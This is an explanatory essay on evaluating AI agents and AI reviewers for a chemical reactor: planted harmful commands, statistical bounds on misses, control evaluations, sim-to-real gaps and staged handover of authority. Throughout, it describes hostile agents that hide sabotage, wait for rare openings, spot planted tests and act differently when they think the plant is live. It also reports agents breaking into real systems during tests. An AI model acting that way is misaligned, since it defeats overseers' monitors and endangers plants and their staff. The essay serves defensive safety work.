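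Testers can separately vary how hard the problem is to spot. The 40 litres could appear as a single figure, or the reviewer might have to work it out from six hours of feed and cooling readings. Engineers also need to write down the right answer to each scenario before the test. They may disagree about the 25-litre scenario, and it is better to find that out before anyone has seen the reviewer's answer.

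Some scenarios should contain no command. For example, if the cooling fails and the agent sends nothing, the reviewer should raise an alarm. Combining the reactor's five main commands with the four kinds of unsafe control action in the *STPA Handbook* gives 20 kinds of scenario to start from.

The engineers will probably adjust the reviewer's instructions after its first mistakes, so they need fresh scenarios to test whether the changes worked. Misra and colleagues recommend three separate sets for future versions of their benchmark: a public set for development, a held-back set with precautions against leaks, and an adversarial set with problems such as stale or conflicting evidence, ambiguous procedures and plants close to a limit. A plant could do the same on a small scale by using each held-back scenario once and storing the set where neither the agent nor the reviewer can read it.

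### Keep planted commands away from the equipment

A reviewer in a test sometimes approves a harmful command, and nothing should happen when it does. Suppose testers send planted commands through the live gate with a hidden label that tells it not to execute them. If the gate overlooked the label once in 10,000 times, the chance that at least one of 300 planted commands would reach the equipment is

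1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ = 3 percent

That is far too high for a catalyst dose. Testers should instead give the reviewer planted commands on a separate computer that is not connected to the controllers and does not hold their password. They can take the surrounding readings and ordinary commands from the plant's records, much as Blakely altered recorded data instead of disturbing the facility.

The test computer shouldn't have an open internet connection either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access for cyber tests in July 2026, and AI agents took unsanctioned action online in 19 instances, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

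Testers should mix planted commands into ordinary ones, because a reviewer that receives a batch of 60 harmful commands could do well by refusing everything. If testers add three planted commands a day to a copy of the reactor's 288 daily commands, they need 20 days for 60 trials and 100 days for 300. Replaying old records is much faster. At a minute each, 300 planted commands take five hours, plus the time for the ordinary commands around them.

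### What a run without misses proves

Suppose the reviewer catches all of n planted scenarios. If its true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on the miss rate, with 95 percent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

For 60 trials, the bound is 4.9 percent. Getting it down to 1 percent takes about 300 trials. Each miss adds to the number required:

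| Misses | Trials needed for a bound of 5% | Trials needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 |
| One | 93 | 473 |
| Two | 124 | 628 |

Testers should choose the number of trials beforehand. If they plan 59, see a miss and keep testing until the result looks acceptable, they can no longer claim 95 percent confidence.

The trials also have to differ from each other. Suppose the testers make 300 scenarios by writing 15 versions of each of the 20 kinds, and the reviewer always treats versions of the same kind alike. The testers then have only 20 independent results, and if the reviewer catches every one, the bound on its miss rate is 14 percent instead of 1 percent. Similarly, giving the reviewer the same scenario 15 times shows whether its answer is consistent, but not whether it can handle other dangers.

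Testers should also report results separately for each kind of scenario, because a hostile agent would choose the kind that the reviewer misses most often. If the reviewer misses none of 15 trials of one kind, the upper bound on its miss rate for that kind is 18 percent. Lowering the bound to 5 percent for each of the 20 kinds would require about 1,200 trials in total.

Running more trials does not show whether the reviewer would catch a danger that nobody planted. For example, if the hazard study overlooked that the agent could fill the dump tank before a batch needs it, the reviewer could pass the whole test even if it would miss that danger every time.

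### Score false alarms separately

A reviewer that refuses every command misses no bad ones, so testers also need to count how often it refuses good ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly refuse about three of the reactor's commands a day, which would take up a quarter of the experts' 12 daily reviews.

False alarms are much easier to measure than misses because ordinary commands are plentiful. A month of the reactor's records contains 8,640 of them. If the reviewer refused 1 percent of these and its errors were independent, its true false-alarm rate would probably be between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Engineers would first have to check that the recorded commands were harmless.

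The fairest way to compare reviewers is to decide how many false alarms the plant can handle, set each reviewer to that rate and compare their misses. Blakely used a limit of 0.1 percent, which would produce about two false alarms a week on the reactor's commands.

The reviewer's miss rate matters most on scenarios that the trusted checks let through. Suppose the rules and the twin stop 90 of 100 planted commands. A reviewer that catches 95 of the 100 has an overall miss rate of 5 percent, but if it catches only five of the ten that got past the other checks, its miss rate on those ten is 50 percent. Testers should also look closely at any easy scenario that the capable reviewer misses and a weaker trusted model catches, because lack of ability is unlikely to explain the miss.

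### Twelve of twenty

*OperAItor* reports an offline test in which the rule-based ADMIT evaluator blocked 12 of 20 rule-breaking proposals, but a planted test this small can establish little.

The researchers list the reasons for the 12 refusals but don't report what happened to the other eight proposals. The simplest reading is that the evaluator accepted them, which would be a miss rate of 40 percent. If the 20 were a random sample of rule-breaking proposals, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share blocked would run from 36 to 81 percent. Alternatively, the eight may never have tested the rules. The evaluator would then have caught 12 out of 12, but that would still only put an upper bound of 22 percent on its miss rate. The project's published run records may show what happened to the eight.

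Both calculations are probably too generous. The 12 refusals fall into only three groups, and fixed rules give the same answer to the same fault every time, so the test contained fewer than 20 independent trials. The researchers say the result is not a statistical estimate of how ADMIT would handle other proposals.

The same test also checked for false alarms. A program with access to the simulation chose the best admissible response in each of the 20 scenarios, and the evaluator accepted all 20. This puts an upper bound of 14 percent on the false-alarm rate, but only for responses already selected for being admissible. An honest agent that documented its work carelessly would be rejected more often, as the main experiment showed.

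### Faults injected into real equipment

Some researchers plant faults in working machinery. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers disturbed a distillation plant by changing setpoints, corrupting sensor data, and adding or removing substances. For most of these experiments, they also ran a matching one without the fault, so misses and false alarms can be measured under nearly the same conditions.

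They usually knew when each disturbance began, so they could also identify a "blind phase" before its effects became visible. A reviewer that examines the command itself can detect a problem during that phase, when software that watches the sensors can't, which is a good reason to have one for catalyst doses.

The plant usually recovered once the researchers removed the disturbance, but not after a fault in the cooling-water supply, when a vessel ran dry and they had to shut the plant down. Even a research plant therefore limits what testers can try.

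Faults are also far more common in collections of injected faults than in a real plant. *FactoryNet* (2026) includes 10,662 laboratory recordings of robots picking up objects, driving screws and inserting pegs. About 72 percent contain an injected fault of one of 27 types. If a monitor caught 95 percent of faults and raised false alarms on 1 percent of normal recordings, more than 99 percent of its alarms on this collection would be genuine. On a plant where 1 command in 100,000 is harmful, the same monitor would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each genuine one. The share of genuine alarms measured on such a collection therefore doesn't apply to a plant, even when the miss and false-alarm rates do.

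Detection rates sometimes don't carry over from a simulator to a real plant either. Blakely used the same method to build disturbances for a simulated chemical process and for data from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Detection rates were lower on the real data, and the drop varied by detector and disturbance. Detectors that did better on the simulator still tended to do better on the real data. Engineers may therefore be able to use a simulated test to choose between two reviewers, but not to predict how much harm the better one will catch on their plant. Blakely's disturbances also didn't adapt to the detectors, whereas a capable opponent's would.

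### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have tested screeners with false threats for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener finds out afterwards whether they caught it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. An industrial plant could apply the same rule to its AI reviewer.

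Planting threats also makes them less rare, which matters because people miss rare things more often. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a rare target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer targets. Training doesn't remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and US airport screeners are also affected. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that well under 1 percent of cases in real baggage checks and cancer screening contain a target.

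A catch rate measured while planted threats are common applies only while they stay common. Airports avoid this problem by planting threats continually. If a facility slips three bad requests a day into its human reviewers' work for a month and then stops, the reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of bad requests afterwards than their scores indicate.

It is less certain whether planting threats makes people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

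All of these experiments tested people. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but one that can see its own long list of past approvals might become more likely to approve the next command. Engineers can test for this by planting the same scenarios first in one in two commands, then in one in 100, and comparing how many the reviewer misses at each rate.

### When planted scenarios look planted

Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. They judged that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects in the bag or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The researchers warn that screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons.

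The 88 percent catch rate may therefore overstate how often screeners catch real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95 percent. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of unrealistic images, but it is a good reason not to assume that screeners catch real threats as often as planted ones.

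The danger is greater with an untrusted AI reviewer, because one that could recognise planted scenarios might refuse all of them and still approve a real attack. It might recognise them by flaws that are easy to leave in by accident, such as a planted dose that arrives at exactly ten o'clock, or cooling readings around it that are smoother than real ones.

Testers can check for this by also planting harmless commands, made with the same software as the harmful ones. If the reviewer refuses 1 percent of real harmless commands but 15 percent of planted harmless ones, it is probably reacting to how the testers build their scenarios. Its catch rate on the planted harmful commands then means little until the testers fix the difference. Matching rates are useful evidence that the reviewer isn't reacting this way, but they don't prove it, because a reviewer that recognised the planted commands could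 deliberately approve the harmless ones.

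## Test in simulation, then hand over authority in stages

Planted scenarios test only whether a reviewer refuses a harmful command. To measure how much damage an AI agent could do while the gate, the monitors, the fallback and the experts all work together, testers have to let an agent attack the whole arrangement. A simulated control evaluation runs these attacks on a digital twin, which testers can restart, because one successful attack on a real reactor could wreck the vessel.

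### What a control evaluation measures

Testers run the same safeguards with two agents. An honest agent tries to do its job, while a hostile one has instructions to cause as much harm as it can without giving itself away. The hostile runs show how much harm gets through. The honest runs show how much useful work the safeguards allow and how often they stop the plant for no good reason. For the reactor, the averages per simulated day might look like this:

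| Arrangement | Harm by the hostile agent | Savings by the honest agent | False stops with the honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed setpoints, no agent | None | None | None |
| Agent without safeguards | $50,000 | $1,000 | None |
| Agent with safeguards | $500 | $900 | One in 50 days |
| Agent with a stricter monitor | $200 | $850 | One in 20 days |

If a stop costs $20,000, the false stops in the third row cost $400 a day, leaving $500 of the honest agent's daily savings. In the last row they cost $1,000 a day, which is more than the agent saves, so the plant would do better with fixed setpoints and no agent.

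Testers should report the worst run as well as the average. An average harm of $500 a day over 1,000 days could mean $500 of wear every day or a single $500,000 accident. As with planted scenarios, these results cover only the attacks somebody thought of.

Simulated days run faster than real ones but still take time. An agent that takes 30 seconds over each of 288 decisions needs 2.4 hours for a simulated day, however fast the twin runs. A thousand simulated days would take 100 days on one computer, or five days with 20 copies running in parallel.

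### Four ways a simulation can mislead

The twin's physics may be wrong. Suppose it predicts that the reactor will warm at 1.5 °C a minute after a loss of cooling, but a new batch of feed reacts faster and warms the real one at 2 °C a minute. The trip then comes after 15 minutes instead of 20, and the time for review falls from ten minutes to five. A monitor that needs eight minutes would pass every simulated test but finish too late in the plant. *OperAItor* couldn't reveal such an error because its twin was a perfect copy of its plant.

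Simulations also tend to leave out delays and faulty sensors. If a thermometer lags by two minutes, the vessel is already 3 °C hotter than the screen shows. The dry-room plant run by Joo and Kim has sensor faults that a realistic simulation would have to copy. One of its four dew-point sensors reads high, so nobody relies on it, and its relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5 percent, where the plant mostly operates. Testing an agent on perfect readings would not show whether it can identify unreliable ones.

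A simulated operator answers on time and follows the procedure, but real operators improvise, and other people may be using the equipment. Two of Joo and Kim's six live temperature runs never reached their target, and both started on weekdays in a chamber still warm from other groups' experiments. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so response times measured in the first month may underestimate those in the second year.

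Better modelling can narrow all three gaps, but it helps less with an agent that behaves differently when it thinks the plant is simulated. A hostile agent could behave well until it reaches real equipment, while an honest one might take risks in simulation because it believes nothing is at stake.

### How well simulated results predict real ones

Robotics researchers often report the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality. A high correlation means that the simulation ranks systems in roughly the right order, but its estimates of their success rates can still be wrong. If three robot policies succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time on the real robot, the correlation is 1, yet every estimate is 30 percentage points too high. A high correlation is therefore enough for choosing a policy, but not for determining whether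 a monitor misses one bad dose in 100 or one in three.

Some of the results described earlier suggest how much simulated and real performance can differ. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier raised a robot's success rate by 3.5 percentage points in simulated tests and by 22.6 points in real ones. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error, but a forecast of the real gain based on the simulated one would have been far too low. Blakely's attack detectors caught less on real data than in simulation, which is the more dangerous kind of difference.

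Tests that replay old records can also mislead. With a text about the plant in its prompt, the language model GLM-5.2 avoided the most tempting misreading in 97.8 percent of Joo and Kim's replayed trials. When the same model ran the live plant, 24 to 68 percent of its factual claims in each run had no support in the evidence it had just received. In the replayed trials it had a fixed question to investigate, but in the live runs it had to wait for hours while the air temperature slowly changed, and it often described the plant without checking it. In two live runs, the software put current readings in every prompt and repeated the request if the model answered without using a tool. In those runs, 31 to 38 percent of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in otherwise similar runs, though the two runs with these changes were also shorter.

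None of this evidence concerns sabotage. Researchers would have to let a hostile agent damage real equipment, perhaps a cheap water tank built for the purpose, to learn whether the harm it does in simulation predicts the harm it does in reality.

### A controller adjusted behind a safety filter

Roll-to-roll machines pull a long sheet of film or paper from one roll to another, and the sheet wrinkles or tears if its tension is wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use language models to design a controller for such a machine in simulation, try it on the machine, diagnose what went wrong and propose changes. Before a change reaches the machine, a safety filter tests it in simulation. The change must keep the motors' torque within limits, improve on the present controller, and satisfy

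largest |y(t; θ + Δθ) − r(t)| < δ, for every Δθ no larger than ε

Here θ stands for the simulation's parameters, such as friction, and Δθ for an error in them. The controller has to keep the tensions and speeds, y, within δ of their targets, r, even if the simulation is somewhat wrong.

The "real" machine in these tests was a second simulation, although the abstract mentions a lab-scale machine. The paper leaves tests on hardware for later. One advantage of using a second simulation is that we know exactly how wrong the design simulation was. Its friction was a third too low, each span of film was a sixth too short, and its random disturbances were a fifth as strong as those in the second simulation.

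| Controller | Typical tension error in the design simulation | Typical tension error on the "real" machine |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.38 N | 2.36 N |
| Conventional alternative that plans ahead | 0.58 N | 1.62 N |
| First choice after two changes | Not given | 1.04 N |

The paper doesn't make it entirely clear whether the two columns describe the same task. If they do, the first choice's error was six times what its simulation predicted, and the option that ranked best in simulation was not the best in practice. Two rounds of changes then cut the error by about 56 percent. In another test, where the film's speed rose tenfold, three rounds cut the error by 82 percent.

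A poor simulation can still be a useful guide if real measurements keep correcting it. I put less weight on the paper's claim that the filter "ensures zero unsafe deployments".

That claim holds only if the simulation correctly predicts what is unsafe. The first controller had also passed its simulated checks, but then let the tension in four of the six spans stray by more than 3 N. The method also learns by trying each version on the machine. That works for a strip of film, which costs little to replace, but a reactor's operators can't try a bad catalyst dose to correct the next one.

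### When the simulation is connected to live systems

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some dating back to April. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the tests were connected to live systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned after the recent run of such incidents that detecting them afterwards will not be enough.

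The label made the wiring mistake worse. An agent that believes its targets are imaginary has little reason to hold back, so the testers lost the agent's own caution at the same moment as they lost the barrier around it. With real actuators, the equivalent mistake would be a cable that somebody forgot to unplug. Engineers who build a test rig around real controllers can take several precautions:

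1. Cut the power or air to the actuators with a switch that locks, and keep the key away from the rig. A "test mode" setting in software is not enough.
2. Before each test, send a harmless signal to every output and watch the equipment to confirm that nothing moves.
3. As with planted commands, keep the plant's passwords and any unnecessary network connections off the rig.
4. Station someone beside the rig with a stop button that works without the rig's software.
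5. Tell the agent that its commands may reach real equipment.

The third precaution follows the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants operators to deny network access by default and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. This warning is a good reason to prefer a locked switch to a setting.

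The last precaution also makes the test more informative, because testers can measure whether the agent behaves differently when told the plant is live. For example, they could run the same 100 scenarios twice with the actuators disconnected, describing the plant as simulated in one set and live in the other. If the description had no effect and the agent attempted harm five times, all five would fall in the "live" set by chance only one time in 32. Equal results would not prove that the agent behaves the same on a live plant, since it might use something other than the description to judge whether the plant is real.

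### Seven stages for handing over authority

CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and using the production plant only after enough testing elsewhere. The NCSC's earlier advice, from May, likewise favours gradual deployment that begins with tightly limited pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Engineers still have to choose the criteria for moving on. For the reactor, they might choose these:

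| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The records cover a year, including known incidents | The agent diagnoses held-back incidents correctly, and the monitor flags under 1% of good commands |
| Simulation with deliberately wrong parameters | The twin matches recent temperatures to within 4 °C | A hostile agent causes no serious harm at any combination tested |
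| Real controllers wired to a simulated plant | The gate and fallback are in their final form | They respond correctly to restarts, lost connections and late replies |
| Silent running beside operators | The agent can read the plant but not write to it | Three months have passed, including a startup and a shutdown, and engineers can explain every serious disagreement |
| Advice only | Operators have practised without the agent | They reject at least 90% of planted bad advice |
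| Narrow closed-loop control | Operators have tested the fallback on the plant itself | Three months have passed with no unexplained refusals |
| Wider authority | Engineers have sorted the new command and tested its safeguards | Never: reviews continue for as long as the agent runs |

Replay is limited because the records show what followed the operators' commands, not what would have followed the agent's. Records can also be incomplete. Joo and Kim used four past incidents, but two were older than the plant's database and had to be rebuilt from the operating journal. They also had to replace an AI model that marked the answers, after finding that it had access to their notes. A plant should check that neither the agent nor its markers can read the expected answers.

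In the second stage, engineers can make six uncertain quantities either too high or too low, including sensor errors and delays, which gives 64 combinations. Suppose the vessel warms 20 percent faster than expected and the cooling takes 20 percent longer to return. The time left for review is then

30 / 1.8 − 2 − 3.6 − 5 = 6.1 minutes

instead of ten. The safeguards have to pass at the worst combination, since a hostile agent can wait for the batch that behaves worst.

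Connecting real controllers to a simulated plant catches mistakes that a model of the chemistry alone would miss, such as a setpoint written to the wrong address or a controller that restarts with outdated values. CISA suggests simulating the controllers in software as a faster option when testers don't need to model physical effects. Simulated controllers are useful for running many tests, but a final check of timing should use real controllers.

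During silent running, the first stage with live readings, the plant follows the operators' commands, so the agent's mistakes never build up. The drifting agent in Rosenthal's distillation study might have looked fine for months beside a competent operator. Engineers should therefore also apply the silent agent's commands to a twin of the plant, where its mistakes can accumulate. The agent may also notice that its commands don't affect the real plant, and a hostile agent could infer that the trial hasn't begun in earnest.

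This stage fits CISA's preference for sending data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent inbound connection. Closed-loop control needs an inbound connection, so the risk rises sharply at that step, even if the agent sends the same commands.

When the agent only gives advice, a high acceptance rate could mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it, which is why the table includes planted bad advice. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's approach to automated cyber defence also starts with the lowest-risk actions, which often consist of advising a person. One of the agency's technology chiefs says that proving an action is low-risk needs more research. The same is true in a plant, where a feed cut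 that looks harmless can empty a drum elsewhere.

Joo and Kim's live runs are a good template for narrow control. Each run let the agent adjust only one setpoint and ended when the agent declared the job finished, time ran out, the gate rejected five commands in a row or a plant safety rule was triggered. The software then restored the original setpoint. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. For the reactor, one threshold might be three rejected commands in an hour.

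The agent's authority should also shrink when the AI model or the reactor changes. A new version of the model should go back to the first stage. After a new cooling pump is installed, the agent should go back to simulation, because the old results are for the reactor without that pump.

### Why quiet months say little about sabotage

Three months without an incident are good evidence that an honest agent can do routine work, but much weaker evidence about what a hostile agent will do. Even if sabotage occurred at random, 1,000 hours without an incident would be compatible with a rate of about 26 attacks a year.

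A hostile agent probably wouldn't strike at random. It might wait for an opening, such as a night when the trip is out of service and unreacted feed has built up. If openings come on average once every M days, the chance that a trial of D days contains none is

e^(−D/M)

For an opening that comes about once a year, the chances are:

| Length of trial | Chance that no opening occurs |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 91% |
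| 90 days | 78% |
| One year | 37% |
| Three years | 5% |

An agent could pass a 90-day trial perfectly because it never had a worthwhile opportunity to cause harm. Extending the trial helps only slowly, and the agent might let the first few opportunities pass.

Testers can instead create openings for sabotage in simulation, hundreds in a week, although an agent that recognises the tests may decline those too. A patient saboteur would have the same record as an honest agent, so it is more dependable to base decisions about the agent's authority on the safeguards than on its record. Operators should widen that authority only when the safeguards have held against a hostile agent in tests and the plant could tolerate the harm that still got through.

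### How real deployments were introduced

Google moved its data-centre cooling from AI recommendations to direct AI control in about two years. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a machine-learning model had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent in a live test. Staff initially reviewed the model's recommendations and carried them out by hand, which took a lot of effort. By 2018 the system was choosing cooling settings itself every five minutes. It discarded actions whose effects it was unsure of, the local control software checked the rest against its own limits, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time. Google also gave up some efficiency by restricting the system to a narrower operating range, and reported average savings of around 30 percent.

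In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical producer JSR let an AI controller run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The controller, which had learned by trial and error, adjusted valves that operators had set by hand. The plant adopted it permanently in 2023, after about a year of use.

Laboratories can give AI more freedom because most failures there are small. At the A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix and heat powders while software chooses the next recipe from the results. A bad recipe usually wastes a sample and some time. But outside chemists disputed many of the new materials the A-Lab reported in 2023, arguing that the automatic analysis of the X-ray measurements was wrong. Somebody other than the AI therefore needs to count the useful work in an evaluation.

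| Deployment | What the AI decides | What a typical mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Cooling settings | Wasted energy or warm servers |
| Yokogawa and JSR | Valves on one column | Product outside its specification |
| A-Lab | Recipes for new materials | A sample and some time |
| Dry-room plant | One setpoint in each run | Air outside its target band |

These examples support the gradual approach, and Google's shows that a controller can achieve useful savings under tight limits. They are weaker precedents for the reactor because most of the mistakes in the table are reversible, and the first two controllers were narrow systems, far less able to plan than a modern language model. Their success came from managing unintentional errors. A 35-day trial would also have had a 91 percent chance of missing an opening that comes once a year, as the earlier table shows.

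### Stopping the agent without abandoning the plant

In its August advice, the NCSC asks operators to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises the advice's three levels as a person in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. He seems to match these respectively to agents that only suggest, agents that need approval for each step and agents that act alone. Other writers use "in the loop" for approval of each step and "on the loop" for a supervisor who can intervene. Because usage differs, plant operators should avoid the labels and write down who must act before a valve moves.

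The agency also says that operators must always be able to "pull the plug", according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. That is sound advice for software, but stopping an agent that controls a plant leaves the machinery in whatever state the agent had put it. CISA's guidance is more useful here because it calls for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and for adding the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety and emergency procedures.

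Both sets of advice are voluntary, and neither gives pass marks for the tests. CISA notes that international AI standards mostly cover office computing, not industrial equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists measures against future risks, including better evaluations for agents and system-theoretic analysis, the type of analysis to which STPA belongs.

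Operators should therefore disconnect the agent themselves as a test, at the worst moments they can find: with two of five catalyst portions in the vessel, during a switch between cooling pumps, and with the setpoint at its 67.5 °C cap. At that cap, a loss of cooling would leave only five minutes for review, so the fallback should begin lowering the setpoint to 60 °C as soon as the agent is disconnected.
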